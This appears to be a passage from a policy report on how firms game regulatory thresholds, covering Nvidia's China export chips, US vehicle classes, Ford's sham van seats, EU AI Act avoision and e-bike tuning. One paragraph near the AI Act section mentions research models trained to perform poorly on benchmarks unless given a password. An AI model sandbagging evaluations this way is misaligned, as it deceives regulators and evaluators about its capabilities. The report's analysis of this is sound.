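Neither rule limited how fast a chip could read its own memory. The 2022 bandwidth test explicitly excluded connections to volatile memory, the working memory that holds a model while it runs, and the 2023 test didn't count bandwidth at all. The omission mattered because a language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the chip has to read the model's parameters for each one.

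When a model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, answers a single user, the chip must read 70 gigabytes from memory for every token. The H20's memory supplies about 4,000 GB/s, so this takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at about two operations per parameter, takes less than half a millisecond. The H100 does the arithmetic almost seven times as fast, but its memory supplies only about 3,350 GB/s, so it needs about 21 milliseconds for each token. The H20 is therefore about 20% faster, close to the advantage that Patel and colleagues reported for language-model inference.

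The H20's advantage disappears when the chip serves many users at once. A single pass through memory can then serve all of them, but each extra request adds arithmetic. In this example, arithmetic speed starts to limit the H20 at about 37 simultaneous requests. With 100 requests, the H100 would be more than twice as fast. This simplified calculation ignores the memory that each conversation takes up, but it shows why the H20 beat the H100 at only some inference work.

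The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Matching the arithmetic of one H100 would take nearly seven H20s. The Bureau had written its rules mainly with training in mind, so leaving memory bandwidth out of the export test may have looked harmless at first. Inference then became more important. The Institute for Progress, which argued in 2025 for blocking H20 sales, explains that developers now use inference chips to generate training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and having its attempts scored. Newer models can also give better answers by using more inference compute on each question. The think tank recommended adding memory bandwidth to the test.

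### How long the compliant chips stayed on sale

The A800 was available for about a year before the October 2023 rule covered it. The Institute for Progress puts the H800's time on the market at nearly seven months. The H20 lasted longer, as Nvidia was due to begin mass production by December 2023, about 16 months before the US government required a licence for it in April 2025. Nvidia took about a month to respond to each new rule.

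Chips delivered before the rule changes stay in use afterward. The Institute for Progress estimated in 2025 that China already had roughly one million H20s and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million, worth $16 billion. It also reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 and R1 models largely on Nvidia chips, the vast majority H800s and H20s. R1's release in January 2025 surprised many American policymakers, who had expected the controls to keep Chinese developers further behind.

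The controls may still have had an effect. DeepSeek's chief executive has said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. The Institute for Progress thinks Chinese companies would have progressed much faster with full access to the best American hardware. Nobody can know what DeepSeek would have built with H100s, but its models show that a developer could reach a very high level with chips the rules had allowed.

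Governments can shorten the delay by giving less warning, though companies then have less time to prepare. When exporters asked for longer notice, the Bureau said a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. According to the Institute for Progress, plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, leaked nearly six months before the controls took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to buy a year's supply.

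### A clear test or a loophole

Nvidia maintains that its chips passed a clear test published by the government. This is a reasonable defence for a company that has to plan products years ahead. Exporters had asked for simpler rules, and in 2023 the Bureau gave them what it called "clear, objective criteria" for calculating TPP. If officials could also punish a company for staying just below the published figure, companies could no longer rely on that figure to know what they may sell.

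Critics reply that the purpose of the limits was as public as the numbers, since the Bureau had said it wanted to stop China from using advanced chips to build AI for military purposes. The Institute for Progress calls the gaps in the controls loopholes and says Chinese companies exploited them to get powerful American hardware.

The critics' case is strongest for the H800. Nvidia reduced the one feature it had to reduce to avoid the rule, and kept the arithmetic speed that makes the chip useful for training. The Bureau's finding about nearly comparable chips suggests that capability, and therefore risk, fell very little. By this report's definition, this was boundary gaming, even if Nvidia broke no law.

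The H20 is harder to classify. It has 85% less arithmetic performance than the H100, so the rule achieved much of its aim for training, the Bureau's main concern. For inference, the H20 was sometimes better than the H100. Whether it counts as gaming or as a safer product depends on whether the government worries more about training or inference, and opinion on that shifted while the chip was on sale.

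Nvidia avoided the export controls legally when it sold the A800 and H800, so US officials could respond only by writing a new rule. By contrast, the Institute for Progress reports that Huawei obtained more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, by ordering them from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies. This violated the controls, and US officials were considering fining TSMC $1 billion.

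### From the H20 to the H200

Officials stopped the H20 in April 2025 without changing the 2023 cutoffs. The Institute for Progress notes that the government relied on a separate restriction on chips that end up in Chinese supercomputers. Since 2022 the Bureau had defined a supercomputer as a system that performs at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200,000 trillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. This threshold applies to a whole cluster, so it comes closer to answering the auditors' complaint of 2000.

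The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one place would reach that level. The three Chinese companies would have needed around 500 separate data centres to use their 1.3 million chips while staying below it. The institute considered this very unlikely, because AI developers gain so much from building large clusters. But it was inferring how the buyers would use the chips, which an exporter can't easily verify after a sale.

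Later in 2025 the administration said it would approve H20 sales after all. It approved only limited quantities, and Chinese regulators banned imports of the chip to encourage companies to buy domestic ones. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

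The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, with more and faster memory. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives its speed as 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832, which is 3.3 times the 4,800 cutoff and almost ten times the 1,600 cutoff. Nvidia had spent three years reducing chips' capabilities to fit under the limits, and the government was now prepared to license a chip that exceeded them.

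The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. The H200 still needs a licence, but officials now consider applications case by case, instead of expecting to refuse them, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The criteria now include memory bandwidth, the feature that made the H20 so useful. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits, with a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s.

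AMD's MI325X, which the Bureau also names as an eligible chip, is much closer to the threshold. It performs roughly 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 20,800, 1% under the threshold. AMD could not have designed it to fit the threshold, because the chip came out before the policy. Officials seem to have set the threshold to include the chip. A small margin is therefore weak evidence that a chip was designed to fit a threshold, unless the chip came out after the rule, as the H20, L20 and L2 did.

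The new policy also gives chip makers much less reason to design special versions for China. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the policy came out. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for US use, so a chip sold only in China would have an allowance of zero. The exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country. These tests can confirm that a chip performs as described but not how the buyer will use it, so the policy also requires buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

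Before the approval, the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI computing power as China in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling. With unlimited H200 sales, it estimated that the United States would gain at most 6.7 times as much as China, and possibly only about the same amount.

Actual shipments have been far smaller than in that scenario. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Yet Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

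By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing was issuing its own import licences case by case. Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips.

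## Moving a product or a company into a lighter legal class

Nvidia had to make its chips slower to get under the export limits, but a maker that changes its product's legal class can leave the product almost unchanged. It finds the feature that decides the class, such as a row of seats, and adds or removes it as cheaply as possible, then claims the lighter class. If officials check only once, the maker may be able to reverse the change later.

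### Family vehicles that are legally trucks

Since the 1970s the United States has had separate fuel-economy standards for passenger cars and light trucks, with easier ones for trucks. eCFR's *Passenger automobile*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines a passenger car as one "manufactured primarily for use" in carrying up to ten people, unless it is capable of off-highway operation. That sounds like a test of purpose, but in practice a list of physical features decides most cases. According to eCFR's *Non-passenger automobile*, as it stood in July 2026, a family vehicle could qualify as a light truck in two main ways:

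- It has at least three rows of seats as standard, and the rear seats fold or come out to leave a flat cargo floor.
- It has four-wheel drive or a loaded weight rating above 6,000 pounds (about 2,700 kg), and meets at least four of five off-road measurements. One is a ground clearance of 20 cm. Another is an approach angle of 28 degrees, which limits how steep a slope the front bumper can clear.

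A minivan can therefore count as a truck because of its third row. A crossover, a tall vehicle built like a car, may have only two rows and a rating below 6,000 pounds. With two-wheel drive it normally counts as a car, but the same model with four-wheel drive counts as a truck if it meets four of the measurements, even though families use both versions the same way.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets fuel economy standards, proposed new rules in December 2025 in *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III*. It calculated that 68% of new light vehicles met the definition of a light truck, and said most of these couldn't realistically drive off road and had little value for moving cargo. NHTSA argued that makers had added features solely to meet the definition, which raised prices and fuel use. It also blamed the separate standards for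 cars and trucks for the near-disappearance of the station wagon. A wagon is legally a car, while the minivans and crossovers that replaced it are mostly trucks.

The 68% figure shows how poorly the definition separates trucks from cars, but not how much the rule changed what companies built. Many buyers want a high seat and four-wheel drive regardless of the rule. NHTSA was also arguing for much looser standards, and it used the distortions as part of its case. Japan's weight classes provide clearer evidence, because the clusters of cars moved when the thresholds did.

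Regulators had already narrowed some routes. Before model year 2012, a vehicle with only two rows could qualify if its owner could remove the seats with simple tools to get a flat floor. A separate test for cargo vans compares cargo space with passenger space. Officials now apply it to the van "as sold to the first retail purchaser" and count a second-row seat as installed even if the maker calls it optional. Companies can ask about a design in advance, and NHTSA told one inquirer by letter that a proposed vehicle would fail the seat-removal test.

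The 2025 proposal went further. According to S&P Global, it would abolish the three-row route, which would reclassify minivans and probably most three-row crossovers as cars. It would also drop one of the five off-road measurements and require vehicles to meet all of the remaining four. NHTSA signed the final rule on 25 September 2026. *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (NHTSA, 2026) confirms that the agency amended the vehicle classes along with the standards, and *Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule* (Cuccio, 2026) reports that some light trucks will be reclassified as cars.

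Moving vehicles between classes can lower the average fuel economy of both classes. Suppose a company sells equal numbers of sedans at 40 miles per gallon (mpg), crossovers at 32 and pickups at 24. While the crossovers count as trucks, the car average is 40 mpg and the truck average is about 27. (The official average is based on fuel used per mile, so it is slightly lower than the ordinary mean.) If the crossovers count as cars instead, the averages fall to about 36 and 24, although no vehicle has changed. NHTSA therefore proposed new targets for both classes at the same time.

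By then, makers had much less to gain from having a vehicle classed as a truck. NHTSA's analysis for the proposal set the civil penalty for missing the standards at zero. In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency also repealed all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles (*Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, 2026).

### Vehicles too heavy for the standards

For many years, the fuel-economy standards did not cover vehicles with a gross vehicle weight rating above 8,500 pounds (about 3,900 kg), including some large family SUVs.

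The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines a vehicle's weight rating as the loaded weight that the manufacturer specifies. To escape the standards, a company with an SUV rated just below 8,500 pounds could fit stronger springs and brakes and specify a higher rating, even if the owner never carried the extra load.

Regulators responded with a class called the medium-duty passenger vehicle. Under *49 C.F.R. Part 523* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the class includes vehicles rated above 8,500 pounds that are "designed primarily to transport passengers". The current rules treat each of these as either a passenger car or a light truck, so a high weight rating no longer removes a family SUV from the system, which still excludes heavy work trucks.

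### The Ford Transit Connect

The United States charged a 25% import duty on cargo vans and 2.5% on passenger vehicles. On a $20,000 van, for example, the duty would be $5,000 or $500. In 2009 Ford began importing a small van, the Transit Connect, from its factory in Turkey. Every one arrived with a second row of seats, including those that customers had ordered as two-seat cargo vans.

According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019), a contractor altered the cargo vans after they cleared customs but before they left the port. Workers unbolted the rear seats, which became scrap, and removed the seat belts. They then bolted a steel panel over the rear footwell and laid a cargo mat. In some vans they also replaced the side windows with solid panels. Removing the seat took less than a minute, and covering the floor took less than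 five minutes.

Ford at first used much the same rear seat as in its passenger version. It then made the seat cheaper in two stages, leaving out the headrests, the folding mechanism and most of the wires that supported a passenger's back. It also stopped painting the frame's visible metal. Before customers ordered the vans in the case, Ford had agreed with the contractor to discard every one of these seats.

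US Customs opened an investigation in 2012 and decided in January 2013 that the vans were cargo vehicles. Ford sued, and in 2017 the Court of International Trade ruled in its favour. The judge considered the van as it was at the border, where it had a cheap but working rear seat. He found that the seat's later removal didn't matter and called the arrangement legitimate tariff engineering, which means designing a product to qualify for a lower duty.

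The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that decision in June 2019. The lower duty applied to vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and the judges held that these words made the van's intended use relevant. They weighed its structure and fittings, how Ford sold it, and how customers used it.

| Evidence | For passengers | For cargo |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Chassis and drivetrain shared with the Ford Focus car; side doors with windows; no barrier behind the front seats | Rear doors that Ford advertised as making loading easy; slightly higher weight rating |
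| Fittings | Seat belts, child locks, coat hooks, interior lights | Temporary rear seats without headrests; no rear airbags, vents or speakers; bare metal floor |
| Sale and use | Little | Brochures for a cargo van; market research showing little appeal for personal use; delivery to every buyer with two seats |

The structure mostly favoured Ford, but the judges decided that the fittings and the use outweighed it.

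### Form at the border or intended use

Ford relied on a long-standing rule, which the Supreme Court stated in 1912, that customs officers must classify goods in their condition on arrival. The appeals judges said they were following this rule and that Ford's plans before importation helped show what the imported van was designed for.

Whether an importer's intention counts can depend on the exact wording of the tariff. In a 1998 case that the judges discussed, an importer wanted its bicycles in a class for bikes "not designed for use with" wide tyres. It had shipped them with narrow tyres and argued that its intention should count. The court refused because that wording covered only bikes unsuitable for wide tyres. But evidence of purpose can help an importer. In 1994 the court accepted Nissan's Pathfinder, an off-road vehicle, as a passenger vehicle, partly because Nissan had marketed it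 for family use.

A test based on a product's form is quick and predictable, but a company can add a feature for inspection and remove it the next day. A test of intended use catches this but is less predictable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) and the National Association of Manufacturers objected that the Ford decision upset settled principles and left importers unsure what duty they owed. The Federal Circuit denied a rehearing in October 2019, and the Supreme Court declined the case in June 2020 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*, 2020).

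Ford's intentions were unusually easy to prove. It built each van to order, and the contractor could tell from one digit of the identification number which vans should lose their seats. If a company shipped identical vans to dealers and let each buyer decide whether to keep the seats, officials would have far less evidence of its intentions. The U.S. government's brief in *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* argues that a vehicle equally suited to people and goods belongs in the cargo class by default, because the passenger purpose must outweigh the cargo purpose.

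In March 2024, Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims for penalties. The government alleged that Ford had misclassified vans with "sham rear seats" from April 2009 to March 2013, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M*. The settlement also covered a separate allegation that Ford had declared too low a value for some vehicles, so the $365 million doesn't measure what the seats alone saved. The department states that the claims were only allegations and that there was no finding of liability. Reuters' *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case* (2024) reported that Ford admitted no liability and said it strongly disagreed with many of the government's descriptions.

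The distinction between avoidance and evasion was little practical help to anyone during those years. A trial judge considered the practice lawful, three appeals judges found the classification wrong, and the settlement came 15 years after the first imports. The appeals court called the seats a sham but did not decide the government's further argument that they were a "disguise or artifice".

### What scholars expect under the AI Act

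The EU's AI Act also sorts companies and products into classes with different duties. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, examine how firms might exploit them. They use the word "avoision" for conduct between avoidance and evasion, and include only behaviour that follows the letter of the law, defeats its purpose and saves the firm money. A firm could aim for any of three results:

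- **Falling outside the law's scope.** When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the definition didn't cover.
- **Qualifying for an exemption.** Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in the international whaling rules.
- **Landing in a lighter category.** Under the AI Act, this could mean a less regulated type of system, a lower risk level or a role with fewer duties.

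The crop and whale cases are documented, but Yew and colleagues are mostly predicting how companies will respond to the AI Act. They note that there was little documentation of avoision in response to the Act when they wrote. No company is publicly known to have changed its role or relabelled a model to escape these duties. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that companies are behaving well, because the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models for only a few months.

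Firms have a financial motive to seek a lighter class. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. The Act's highest fines, €35 million or 7% of global revenue, also give firms a reason to stay within its wording.

**Provider or deployer.** A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work and has lighter duties. If a deployer substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, it takes over the provider's duties. Yew and colleagues predict that providers will define the intended purpose narrowly, so that more customers use the system outside it and become responsible. Deployers may steer a system with written instructions instead of fine-tuning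 it, even if the effect is the same, because they can then argue that they haven't modified it. For general-purpose models, the Commission normally treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

A similar dispute has arisen under European data-protection law, which places lighter duties on a company that merely processes personal data than on the data's "controller". Microsoft argued that schools were the controllers and therefore had to tell students how their data was used. This shows that large technology companies dispute their legal roles, but not that Microsoft designed its product to get the lighter one.

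The Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Yew and colleagues warn that the exclusion doesn't clearly leave out commercial research, so a firm could label work as research and let the results "leak" into its products.

The European Commission has limited this route for general-purpose models. In its view, a company places a model on the market even by using it in an internal process, if that process is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A bank couldn't claim that its model was only for research while using it to decide on loans. The position is less clear for a model that a developer uses only to help its own researchers. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold, which can be well before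 release.

**Open-source models.** Providers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also don't need a representative there. Yew and colleagues expect some "open-washing", in which a company claims the exemption but withholds important parts of the model or restricts access to it.

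The Commission's guidelines, published after their paper, make this harder. The licence must allow anyone to use, modify and distribute the model without monetisation, and the provider must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on use. An exempt provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so an open licence can't release the most capable models from their safety duties, and it mainly saves smaller developers paperwork. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

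**A general label for a specific product.** AI systems for education can count as high-risk, which brings heavier duties than those for general-purpose models. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm could present an educational product as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools. They point to general models already sold in education, but those sales aren't necessarily evasion, since a company may sell a general model to schools simply because it works there. If the firm built a separate system for grading students on top of the model, the general-purpose label also wouldn't settle whether that system is high-risk.

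The closest AI equivalent to Ford's removable seat would be a model that performs badly only while someone tests it. Researchers have trained models to give weak answers on a benchmark unless the user supplies a password. No developer is known to have done this to stay in a lighter tier. Volkswagen evaded emissions rules in a comparable way, using software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests.

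### Telling a real choice from a label

Choosing a product's legal class is often an ordinary business decision. A company that adds a third row of seats because large families want one has made a more useful vehicle, even if it also welcomes the easier fuel target. A developer that publishes its model's parameters gives competitors something valuable, which the open-source exemption is meant to encourage.

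To tell such choices from boundary gaming, regulators can start by asking whether the feature that decides the legal class is useful to the user. Ford's rear seats were no use to the buyers of its cargo vans, who never saw them. Four-wheel drive is a harder case because it helps drivers in snowy places even if they never leave the road. The problem with a four-wheel-drive crossover lies more in the legal definition, which treats four-wheel drive as evidence that a vehicle is a truck.

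Marketing is useful evidence of a product's purpose because a company has to tell its customers what the product is for. Ford's brochures advertised cargo space in a vehicle that the company declared to customs as a passenger vehicle. An AI regulator could compare what a firm tells schools about a model with the purpose the firm states in its documentation. Companies can adjust their advertising once they know officials read it, but they lose sales if they hide the product's main use.

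Evidence of how a product is actually used is the hardest to fake, but it usually becomes available late. Customs officers could follow Ford's vans from the ship to the contractor. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can often see what customers do with it, and a regulator could ask for those records. The developer of an open-weight model may have no such records.

All of this takes more staff and judgement than checking a number, so regulators also look for measurements that track function more closely. NHTSA's 2025 proposal included a "work factor" based on how much a vehicle can carry and tow, which is a better indicator of a truck's function than folding seats are. Manufacturers would still set one of its inputs, because a vehicle's payload is the gross weight rating they specify minus its empty weight.

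## Removing the limiter after sale: e-bikes, mopeds and motorcycles

Ford's contractor altered the vans before they reached customers. With e-bikes, the owner usually makes the change, by buying a bike that meets every rule and later disabling the limiter that kept it legal. The maker and the shop may have done nothing wrong, and the police have to look for altered bikes among millions that look the same from outside.

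### What each class costs the rider

European law distinguishes the pedelec, whose motor stops helping at 25 km/h, from the speed pedelec, which helps up to 45 km/h and counts as a type of moped. Many American states instead divide e-bikes into three classes. *SB 1167* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Transportation, describes California's version.

| Class | Motor help ends at | Licence | Insurance | Other rules |
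|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedelec (Germany) | 25 km/h | None | None | Helmet optional; may use cycle paths |
| Speed pedelec (Germany) | 45 km/h | Moped licence | Compulsory | Helmet; generally no cycle paths |
| California class 1 | 20 mph (32 km/h), while pedalling | None | None | Helmet under 18 |
| California class 2 | 20 mph, pedalling or not | None | None | Helmet under 18 |
| California class 3 | 28 mph (45 km/h), while pedalling | None | None | Minimum age 16; helmet for all |
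| California moped | 30 mph (48 km/h) | Motorcycle licence | None | Registration; helmet for all |

A Californian who wants assistance up to 45 km/h can buy a class 3 bike and ride it without a licence. A German who wants the same speed must either get a licence and an insurance plate and give up most cycle paths, or tune a pedelec. So the temptation to remove a limiter depends on where the law sets the threshold as well as on how fast people want to go.

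Tuning a pedelec doesn't make it a legal speed pedelec. The maker of a speed pedelec needs design approval for it, which a tuned bike lacks. ZIV also warns that the brakes, frame and forks of an ordinary e-bike can't withstand constantly higher speeds.

### One limiter between two classes

A pedelec's limiter is usually just a speed sensor and a piece of software. The motor could keep assisting past 25 km/h, so the limiter is often all that keeps the bike in the lighter class, and tuning bypasses it. Nvidia's export chips were harder to alter because their limits were in the hardware.

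A rough calculation shows how much speed the limiter holds back. Suppose an upright rider and the bike together weigh 105 kg and travel on a flat road without wind. With typical values for air drag and tyre friction, the power needed at a speed of v metres per second is about

P = 0.36v³ + 8.2v watts

| Speed | Power needed |
|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 180 W |
| 45 km/h | 800 W |
| 60 km/h | 1,800 W |
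| 75 km/h | 3,400 W |

If a motor rated at 250 W supplies 600 W in a burst and the rider adds 150 W, the bike reaches about 44 km/h. Just removing the limiter can therefore bring a pedelec close to the top speed of the next class, at least until the motor overheats.

Some of the speeds in news reports are too high for this explanation. An importer quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Tampered electric bicycles clock triple the legal speed, police warn* (2026) said bikes complied with the 25 km/h limit when they left the shop, and users then unlocked up to three times that speed. A bike needs more than ten times a pedelec's rated power to travel at 75 km/h, so either the figure is exaggerated or the bikes were never ordinary pedelecs. Politis' *Safety Risks From Modified Electric Two-Wheelers On Cyprus Roads* describes vehicles sold as e-bikes with throttles, motors of 800 to 2,000 W and top speeds of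 45 to 60 km/h. Those figures fit the table well.

An owner who removes the limiter from a real pedelec poses a different problem from a seller who sells a small electric motorcycle as a bicycle, perhaps with a speed setting that nobody expects the buyer to keep. Better limiters would help with the first problem but do little about the second. Most statistics on "illegal e-bikes" mix the two.

### How fast people normally ride

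The best measurements of ordinary riding come from *The German Naturalistic Cycling Study* (Schleinitz, Petzoldt and colleagues, 2017). The researchers recruited 90 people in and around Chemnitz in 2012 and fitted each rider's own bike with a wheel sensor and two cameras for four weeks. Complete data from 85 riders covered 4,327 trips and 16,873 km.

| Bike type | Riders | Average age | Average speed |
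|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bicycle | 28 | 52 | 15.3 km/h |
| Pedelec | 48 | 54 | 17.4 km/h |
| Speed pedelec | 9 | 37 | 24.5 km/h |

Pedelec riders averaged well under their legal limit of 25 km/h and were only about 2 km/h faster than riders of ordinary bicycles. Pedelec riders aged 65 and over averaged 14.8 km/h, slower than riders under 41 on ordinary bicycles. The limit probably makes little difference to many owners.

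The speed pedelecs were 7 km/h faster than the pedelecs, which roughly doubles the energy of an impact for the same weight. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, but all nine speed pedelec riders were men who had chosen to buy a fast bike. The study didn't measure tuning, but the comparison is a rough guide to what tuning might do to speed, since people who tune their bikes have also chosen speed. One rider in the pedelec group averaged 31 km/h, so that rider was either very fit or had a bike without a working limiter.

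### How many e-bikes are tuned

Bucsuházy, Vedra and colleagues (2026), in *Users of modified pedelecs*, surveyed Czech e-bike riders online and in the field, with 1,006 complete interviews. About 10% had a modified bike. These riders were more often male, younger and used to riding long distances. They were also less likely to wear a helmet, and more likely to drink before riding and to have had a crash.

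With a random sample of that size, the 10% figure would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The larger uncertainty comes from who answered and what they admitted. If only two-thirds of the people with modified bikes admitted it, the real share would be 15%. If enthusiasts with modified bikes were twice as likely as other riders to take part, the real share would be about 5%.

German figures fall in a similar range. The German Police Union estimates that up to 10% of pedelecs have been tampered with (Bland, 2026, *EMEC-Prototyping develops mobile test bench to detect illegally tuned e-bikes*). In a Technical University of Dresden survey of delivery riders, also reported by Bland, 7% said they had tuned their bike for speed and a further 4% said they had converted it to run without pedalling. A higher share would not have been surprising, since delivery riders gain more from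 speed than most people do, but some may have feared for their jobs if they told the truth.

Sales of tuning kits are a check that doesn't depend on riders' honesty. *The Need for Speed* (Kaether, 2024) includes estimates by Ernst Brust, a court expert on e-bikes, who extrapolated from conversations with individual shops.

| Year | Kits sold in Germany | Pedelecs sold | Kits per 100 pedelecs |
|---|---|---|---|
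| 2018 | 50,000 | 1.0 million | 5 |
| 2019 | 70,000 | 1.4 million | 5 |
| 2020 | 200,000 | 2.0 million | 10 |
| 2021 | 140,000 | 2.0 million | 7 |
| 2022 | 265,000 | 2.2 million | 12 |

The total is 725,000 kits. Germany had more than 11 million e-bikes by the end of 2023, so if every kit were still on a bike, about 7% of e-bikes there would have one. The true share could be lower, because some kits will have worn out or gone to people who already owned one, or higher, because the sales figures may not include tuning that needs only software. A share between 5% and 15% seems plausible for both countries, but these sources aren't enough to confirm it.

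Police figures are even harder to interpret, because seizures rise when police look harder, even if the number of illegal bikes stays the same. ebiketips' *“No place on our roads and pavements,” says government* (2026) reported an 83% rise in e-bike seizures in the United Kingdom, based on figures from 31 forces that included 7,049 bikes.

Surveys at schools in Marin and San Mateo counties, California, found that 88% and 87% of the devices surveyed, respectively, were bicycles with electric motors that didn't meet the legal definition of an e-bike. Some students had put fake class stickers on theirs. The committee's analysis treats this mainly as a problem of what companies sell, particularly to children, so the figures are weak evidence of how many owners removed a limiter.

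### Crashes and injuries

The Czech finding doesn't prove that modifying a bike causes crashes. The riders with modified bikes were younger, drank more and rode further. At the same risk per kilometre, someone who rides twice as far will have about twice as many crashes. The survey also included only about 100 riders with modified bikes, so a crash share of 20% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

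Faster bikes probably still cause worse injuries. Schleinitz and colleagues cite a projection by Scaramuzza and Clausen that raising the average speed of all cycling by 6 km/h would increase severe injuries by about 150% and deaths by 350%. If a tenth of riders tuned their bikes, the overall average would rise by far less than 6 km/h.

Hospital records don't separate tuned bikes from other e-bikes either. California's hospitals treated 4,757 e-bike riders in 2023, compared with 44,039 riders of ordinary bicycles. They admitted 17% of the e-bike riders and 11% of the ordinary cyclists, but for injuries on streets the shares were almost equal. In a study of emergency patients reported by the cycling site road.cc, riders of e-bikes or illegally modified bikes were 41% more likely than other cyclists to have head or neck injuries. The study attributed this to more drinking and less helmet use.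 Adam Tranter, a former cycling commissioner for the West Midlands, objected that hospitals use the word "e-bike" too loosely.

A hospital that records a 2,000 W motorcycle as an e-bike makes legal e-bikes look more dangerous and provides no information about tuned ones. European Cycling Industries (2026), successor to the confederation CONEBI, acknowledges that consistent, comparable data on non-compliant e-bikes don't exist for every EU country. The industry is campaigning against these bikes, so it would gain from better data.

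### Who gains and who pays

Removing the limiter saves the rider time. At the average speeds in the German study, a 10 km trip takes about 34 minutes on a pedelec and 24 on a speed pedelec. The owner of a tuned pedelec might save about as much time without buying insurance. The seller of the tuning kit earns money whether or not the police catch the customer.

Removing the limiter also has drawbacks for the rider. Parts wear faster, workshops refuse repairs, and the owner loses the guarantee. According to Brust, the rider's insurance no longer applies after an accident, even if tuning didn't cause it, and a serious injury to someone else could bankrupt the rider.

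Removing the limiter also puts other people at risk. In American hospital data that the Californian committee cites, bystanders made up 4% of patients in e-bike incidents, and 12% of bystanders struck by e-bikes needed admission, compared with 5% of those struck by ordinary bicycles. TechRadar's *Hacking your e-bike for extra speed risks spoiling everyone's fun* warns that widespread tuning could also affect owners of legal bikes, by leading governments to require licences and insurance for all e-bikes and to ban them from cycle paths. If insurance cost €50 a year, the owners of Germany's 17 million e-bikes would pay €850 million annually, though most of them would never have tuned a bike. Individual tuners have little reason to consider this, because one more tuned bike barely changes the chance of a new law.

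California has already come close to rules of this kind. eBikes International's *eBikes Fall 2026* (2026) reports that a bill to cut the state's motor limit from 750 W to 250 W failed to advance. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2346* (2026) describes another bill, which proposed to limit e-bike riders under 16 to 15 mph and to let local authorities set speed limits on cycle paths. Those limits would also apply to riders of legal bikes.

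The German e-bike industry would rather accept tighter technical limits than lose e-bikes' legal status as bicycles. ZIV (2025) reports that its members voted unanimously to keep that status, and that majorities above 80% supported the more contested limits meant to secure it.

### Pledges and tamper detection

In 2021, 15 national associations and 68 companies, including the motor makers Bosch and Shimano, signed a commitment against tampering, according to Bike Europe's *EN 15194*. The penalties are mild. Under CONEBI (2021), a company that helps people tamper with e-bikes damages its reputation, receives a warning from a business partner and is removed from the list of signatories. A company whose business is selling tampering kits has no reason to sign, so the penalties don't apply to it.

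Brust estimates that kit sales almost doubled in 2022, the first full year after the pledge. His figures vary too much from year to year to show that the pledge failed, but they contain no sign that it worked.

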